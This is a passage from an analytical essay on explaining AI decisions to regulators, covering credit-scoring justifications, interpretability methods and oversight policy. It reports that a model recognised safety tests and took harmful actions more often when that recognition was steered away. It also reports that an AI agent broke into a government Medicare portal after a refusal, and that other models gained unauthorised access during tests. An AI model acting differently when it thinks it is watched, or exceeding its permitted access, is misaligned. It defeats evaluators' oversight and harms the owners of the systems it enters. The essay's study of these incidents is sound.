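Górski bases the duty to justify on the new Consumer Credit Directive and thinks Article 86 of the AI Act does not apply to credit scoring because the directive already provides a right to an explanation. That seems plausible for most consumer loans, but Article 86 could still matter for mortgages, which the directive does not cover.

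A justification is useful because it commits the bank to reasons that someone can challenge, but it may have little to do with what the model did. Górski suggests that language models could eventually write these justifications from the case file and the output of explanation tools, and warns that they could invent facts. Even a justification without invented facts could mislead, as American credit-denial notices can. The bank might cite debt as its reason for rejecting the applicant with income 0.7 and debt 0.6, without mentioning that someone with the same debt and a lower income got a loan. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a plausible argument written afterwards should not be enough.

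A right to test the model would let the applicant immediately show that the letter was misleading. They could resubmit the form with an income of 0.5, see it approved, and ask the bank to reconcile that result with its stated reason. The two proposals therefore work better together.

Sovrano and colleagues tried to help companies choose among existing explanation methods. They identified the properties that the AI Act's explanation duties call for, such as faithfulness to the model and stability, and marked each as mandatory, partial or optional. Their formula combines these markings with ratings of each method to give it a score between 0 and 1 for each article of the Act. They say the score does not prove compliance.

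Such a table could help a company reject an obviously unsuitable method. But it gives each method the same ratings whatever model it explains, which is hard to reconcile with the theorems. SHAP gets 5 out of 5 on two of the three measures of faithfulness, which may be fair when its values are computed exactly. Even exact values can be informative for a shallow tree but uninformative for a deep one, so a regulator would need to rate the method and the model together.

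### What engineers can fix and what needs a rule

| Obstacle | What engineers can do | What a rule has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation reveals nothing about similar cases | build a simpler model, or prove how steadily it behaves near the applicant | whether the bank must do so and tell the applicant |
| The bank can pick a convenient explanation | rule out methods that ignore the model | who chooses the method, or the questions |
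| Equally good models disagree | average their scores and report the split | how close a split entitles someone to a review |
| The file is wrong | rerun the model on corrected data | who can see the file and demand a correction |
| The model lacks a decisive fact | include that kind of fact in later models | who must consider the fact, with power to reverse the decision |
| The test system differs from the real one | keep logs that reveal the difference | who may inspect the logs, and the penalty for cheating |

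Engineers can already meet most of the requirements in the middle column, but companies have little reason to do so unless they are forced to. The main exception is proving how a large network behaves on inputs close to one applicant's. Katz and colleagues could prove this kind of property only for small networks, so meeting the requirement in the first row is still a research problem for a network with a billion weights. A bank can avoid the problem by using a simpler model, at least for ordinary loans.

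The evidence for the rules is incomplete because none of these researchers followed real applicants as they tried to overturn decisions. It therefore doesn't show how many applicants would use a test system or win because of it. A regulator could find out by offering access to the system to a randomly chosen half of a lender's refused applicants and comparing how many in each half get their refusals reversed.

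## Large models and the evidence interpretability can give a regulator, 2023 to 2026

A bank can replace a network it cannot explain with a simpler model, but large language models have no simple substitute. Annex IV of the AI Act will still require a company that builds a high-risk system on a large language model to document the system's general logic. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a trained network's computation from its internal parts, is the obvious source for such an account, but so far it has produced only partial explanations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

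Even a correct insight into a model is evidence for a regulator only if another expert can confirm it and someone outside the company has access to the model.

### Features, circuits and switching parts off

A language model turns each word it reads into a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer then alters. In the six-weight loan network, h1 and h2 are activations. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something a person could name, such as French text or a question about medicine.

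It would be convenient if each hidden unit, or neuron, stood for one feature, but many seem to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Most researchers concluded that networks pack in more concepts than they have neurons, and many began using sparse autoencoders to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns d₁, d₂, … and describes each list of activations a as a sum of a few of them. It minimises

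‖a − Σ fⱼdⱼ‖² + λ · Σ |fⱼ|

where fⱼ is the strength of pattern j. The formula penalises inaccurate descriptions, and λ sets the extra penalty for using many patterns at once. Researchers then name each pattern by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

A circuit is a small set of a network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe activation patching, a common way to find one. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that produce different answers, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes.

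The loan network approves an applicant with income 0.5 and debt 0.6 but refuses one with income 0.7 and the same debt. A researcher can rerun the refused application with one hidden value copied from the approved application.

| Change to the refused application | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.1 | refused |
| h1 lowered from 0.8 to 0.4 | −0.5 | refused |
| h2 lowered from 0.3 to 0.1 | 0.5 | approved |

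Only h2 reverses the decision, so the circuit behind this odd refusal runs through h2.

Researchers also test components by switching them off, which requires choosing a value that counts as "off". The applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.8 has a score of 0.4 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.8. If the researcher sets h2 to zero, the score becomes 0.4 and the network approves the loan, so h2 seems to cause the refusal. If the researcher instead sets h2 to its average over all possible applicants, which is 1/6, the score is −0.1 and the network still refuses the loan. The choice also affects the result for h1, since setting it to zero lowers the score and setting it to its average raises it. Both methods are standard, and nothing in the network determines which one is right.

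### A model that recognised its tests

Researchers at Anthropic used features to check a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model, without tracing a complete circuit. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarises the figures from the company's report on the model.

The test consisted of 100 scenarios designed to elicit harmful behavior from the model. It never behaved harmfully, but in over 80% of the scenarios its output described the situation as a possible test. A regulator who saw only the perfect result could not have known whether the model would behave as well in real use.

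The researchers looked for directions in the activations that seemed to carry this suspicion. They found some by comparing the activations for a sentence introducing a fictional scenario with those for a sentence introducing a real one. They then pushed the activations away from these directions while the model worked through the scenarios, a technique called steering. The model mentioned tests less often, and with some directions it took the harmful action up to 8% or 9% of the time, although the rate was between 0 and 5% in most settings. Steering in random directions had neither effect, so the changes were probably not just the result of damage to the model.

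Anthropic's researchers thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and they did not conclude that it had been scheming. Even the worst steered result was no worse than the previous model's, at about 11%. But the test alone gave a rate of zero, and the researchers needed access to the model's internals to learn how much that rate depended on the model recognising the test, a kind of behaviour Rost had worried about.

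Anthropic has since tried to make such findings readable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together, one to describe a list of activations in words and the other to rebuild the activations from that description. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

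The researchers confirmed these findings with other techniques. This was necessary because the training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activations, and does not directly reward them for being faithful or easy to understand. A regulator who received only the descriptions would face much the same problem as with any other post-hoc explanation, which can be fluent but wrong.

### Hopes and second thoughts

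Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known statement of the hopes for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compared the aim to a brain scan that could reveal a model's tendency to deceive or seek power, and wanted interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027. He also treated opacity as a legal obstacle that research could remove, noting that lenders cannot use models they can't explain where the law requires them to explain mortgage decisions. But he thought it was too early for the law to require such scans, because nobody could yet say what companies should have to do. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices instead, including how they use interpretability.

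In the same year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised to get past its safeguards. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which included unfamiliar disguises and harmless requests that looked harmful.

The best detector was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations at one point in the model, with weights learned from labelled examples. It was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector using one feature from a sparse autoencoder could not even fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

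The autoencoders did help the team notice formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, which a detector might have exploited. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, so even this advantage was doubtful. Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they did not think the tool useless.

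A linear probe is a long list of weights that separates two sets of examples, and it may mix many concepts that nobody has identified. Engineers trust it because tests show that it works on new cases, even if they don't understand what it measures, much as they trust a network that has passed its road tests. A probe can alert a company to a harmful request without giving the requester any reason they could dispute.

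By December 2025 the DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress, a change it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, team member Neel Nanda named the Sonnet 4.5 study as an influence.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention and finding the causes of incidents. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models'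 written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence of what they do.

These changes suggest that regulators should not plan on having a full account of a large model soon, since two of the leading teams no longer make it their main goal. They do not show that such an account is impossible.

### Readable neurons in growing numbers

Some researchers are more optimistic. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field misread its early evidence, and that the tangled neurons in the old image network came mostly from design flaws and weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata believes people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights.

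*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models' neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time, and that they are predictable and easy to describe briefly. In the one model tested for sparsity, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer raised the prediction error by just 2.9%.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the independent researcher inneratom-ai (2026) extended that test to 23 open models. Allowing the same 2.9% rise in error, the researcher found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Søgaard's argument about size applies even if every neuron has a clear meaning, because someone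 tracing a single step of the largest model would still have to keep track of all the neurons that step needs.

However, a regulator may not need the whole trace. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about computer security. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and individual neurons helped show how. An inspector who only quizzed such a model would see wrong answers and might conclude the knowledge was gone. Whether a developer has removed specific knowledge is a narrow question, and interpretability seems much better at answering narrow questions than at describing a model's general logic.

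### Would two analysts file the same account?

An analyst who tries to describe a model's logic has to choose many settings, as with the two methods of switching off h2. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much those choices affect what a company would tell a regulator.

Mahale studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, on a task called indirect object identification. In a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", the model should continue with "Anna". GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components, and the analyst's software picks out the ones that seem to perform the task. Mahale varied seven choices:

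- the objective used to rank connections (seven options)
- the way of switching a component off (seven)
- the altered sentences used for comparison (up to four)
- the measure of how well a circuit performs (four)
- the threshold a circuit has to reach (three)
- the wording of the prompts (two)
- the random sample of prompts (five)

Every option came from published software or research, and Mahale fixed the plan before the main run. One ranking objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit reached the threshold in 8,279 of them, and the remaining 7,561 produced a result.

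A fixed program then turned each circuit into a standard statement of the kind a company might file under the AI Act. The main version, written for the people who oversee a system, gives the layers that do most of the work (early, middle or late) and the size of the circuit (sparse, moderate or distributed). The circuits produced nine different statements. Mahale calculated how often two randomly chosen combinations of settings would lead to different ones:

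flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

N is 7,561, and n_c is the number of combinations that produced statement c. The rate would be zero if all analysts filed the same statement and about 89% if the nine statements were equally common. The actual rate was 73.2%.

The most common statement, which accounted for 41.1% of the results, attributes the behaviour to a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, attributes it to a sparse circuit in the late layers. A regulator who received both could not treat them as different summaries of one mechanism. Mahale proposes that a regulator should accept a statement only if it reaches a set share of the results, such as 80%, 90% or 95%. The most common statement falls well below all three.

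Vaguer statements did not solve the problem. Mahale also wrote a version for people affected by a decision, based on Article 86. Its coarsest form had only two possible statements, but 39.5% of pairs still differed.

### How much of the disagreement survives

Mahale then looked for ways to make the results more consistent.

| Comparison | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| all results | 73.2% |
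| same method of switching components off | 70.1% |
| same measure of performance | 59.4% |
| circuit size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| only circuits with the same number of connections | 27.5% |
| only circuits with the same number of connections, and size left out of the statement | 27.1% |
| random circuits under the same restrictions as the 27.1% figure | 38.2% |

No single setting explains the disagreement. Of the choices analysts make directly, the performance measure has the most influence, but even if a standards body required everyone to use the same one, statements would still differ in 59.4% of pairs. Circuit size matters far more, but it results from analysts' other choices.

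Under the strictest comparison, the analysts' circuits yielded more consistent statements than random circuits did, so the software finds something real about the model. The median pair of circuits shares only 4% of its connections, but the average overlap is about 45 times what chance would produce for circuits of typical size.

The fall to about 27% is less reassuring than it looks. By Mahale's counts, almost nine-tenths of the same-size pairs behind the 27.5% figure involve either circuits with 10 connections or circuits with 10,000. Statements about the small circuits differed in 45% of pairs, while those about the large ones never differed. The large circuits probably touch so many of the model's 156 components that only one statement is possible, and that statement hardly narrows anything down.

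Mahale found evidence against another explanation for the disagreement, that a model has several circuits that do the same job and analysts who find different ones are all correct. Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same examples right, as interchangeable circuits would. They matched on 60% of examples, but two unrelated circuits with the same accuracy would match almost as often by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.015.

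The experiment covers one small, old model and one simple task. Mahale planned a replication on a second small model but had not run it by August 2026, and says the effect could be stronger or weaker in larger models. The experiment gives every published setting equal weight, while experienced analysts may have good reasons to avoid some of them. The 73.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often real filings would conflict. Even so, it puts the burden on a company that files a circuit to show that a different analyst would reach the same result.

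### Agreement, truth and use

A standards body could end the disagreement among analysts by prescribing every setting, but the analysts could then all be wrong. For example, guided backpropagation gives the same explanation of the loan network every time, but that explanation would not change if engineers made the network much worse.

Lan and colleagues propose a slower approach, in which researchers keep criticising and repeating published findings on a public platform, and the practices that hold up become guidelines for auditors. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods made them impossible to compare. The checks they list include trying a method on a random model, testing on cases that were not hand-picked, and changing a component to see whether it matters. They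 warn against treating a completed checklist as proof.

Mahale's threshold would suit a court better if it were combined with the checks that Lan and colleagues describe. The threshold shows whether an account depends on who produced it, while the checks can expose an account that is stable but false. Someone other than the vendor needs to carry out both.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge their work by whether it leads to decisions that people would not otherwise have made. They complain that circuit methods tend to produce statements like "layers 7 and 9 interact together", which do not help a developer fix a fault. Mahale's statements have the same weakness. Even if every analyst agreed that a credit model relies on a distributed circuit in its early layers, a refused borrower could not use that to contest the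 decision, and an inspector would still not know whether the model treats income sensibly.

Orgad and colleagues also point out that most interpretability methods require the model's weights. People want interpretability largely because they worry about the most powerful models, and companies often keep those models' weights private. Outside researchers can repeat Mahale's work on GPT-2 small, but they would need Anthropic's help to repeat its steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

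### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents the government later tabled in parliament.

OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The government said no personal information was involved. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the agent to someone climbing a fence that was not particularly high, without being asked to.

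OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of old test and training runs. OpenAI told the Australians another 29 days later, by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency responsible, noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. According to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public two days later and said that OpenAI had taken "way too long".

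An account of the agent's internal computation might help explain why it kept going after the refusal, but nobody has published one. The Australians could close the portal or move the data without it, once they knew that the breach had happened. Better monitoring of the agent's actions could have alerted OpenAI to the breach during the first 54 days. For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about it and the government did not, so the obstacle in that period was secrecy rather than complexity. The further delay inside the Australian government shows that disclosure also depends on someone being ready to receive it.

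Other companies have disclosed incidents voluntarily. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed its July report that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. The company said it was planning an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Such a review gives outsiders more evidence than an internal investigation would, but it happens only if the company invites the reviewers.

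Henry reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models with human feedback, complained in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 that the evidence needed to forecast the next few months is "closely held proprietary information" inside AI companies. The public therefore relies on a few outside researchers who get to review it.

### Outside tests, capability limits and institutional reform

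The heads of the leading companies have proposed rules that would reveal more of this information. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

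Evaluators inside a company could examine an incident before the company decides whom to tell, which Australian officials could not do. If they also had access to the weights, they could repeat experiments like the one on Sonnet 4.5. The plan would be less useful to those who think people in power must give reasons the public can assess, unless the evaluators could publish their findings. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the charge that a company is shaping the rules to suit itself. That is a reason to watch who writes and pays for the tests, but it does not show that outside testing is a bad idea.

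On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they suggested measuring models by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

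perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model's perplexity falls as its predictions improve. A model that gives three successive words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time.

An inspector could calculate a model's perplexity without understanding anything inside the model, which makes the measure attractive to regulators of opaque systems. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). For example, a company could train a model to be a much better programmer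 or negotiator without training it further on text prediction, and its perplexity might barely change.

Kaplan's objection seems right, and it applies to any single number used to decide whether a company may proceed. Perplexity also measures ability rather than conduct. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was a problem because of what it did when it was refused, and measuring its skill at predicting text would not have revealed that.

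Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put less weight on the models themselves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But they expect the pace of change in people and organisations to determine its effects, so they call for institutional reform. They consider society's resilience, its capacity to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

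The Medicare breach fits their view well. A legal deadline for reporting incidents, a staffed office to receive the reports and a better-protected portal would all have helped, whatever model the agent ran on. None of these required progress in interpretability or an agreed measure of capability.

Their approach is weaker if the danger arrives faster than institutions can adapt. Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and legislatures have taken longer than that to decide what a bank must tell a borrower it refuses. Limits and outside tests at the companies could take effect sooner, but they would also need institutions that can check a company's figures, decide when its safeguards are adequate, and stop the company if they are not.
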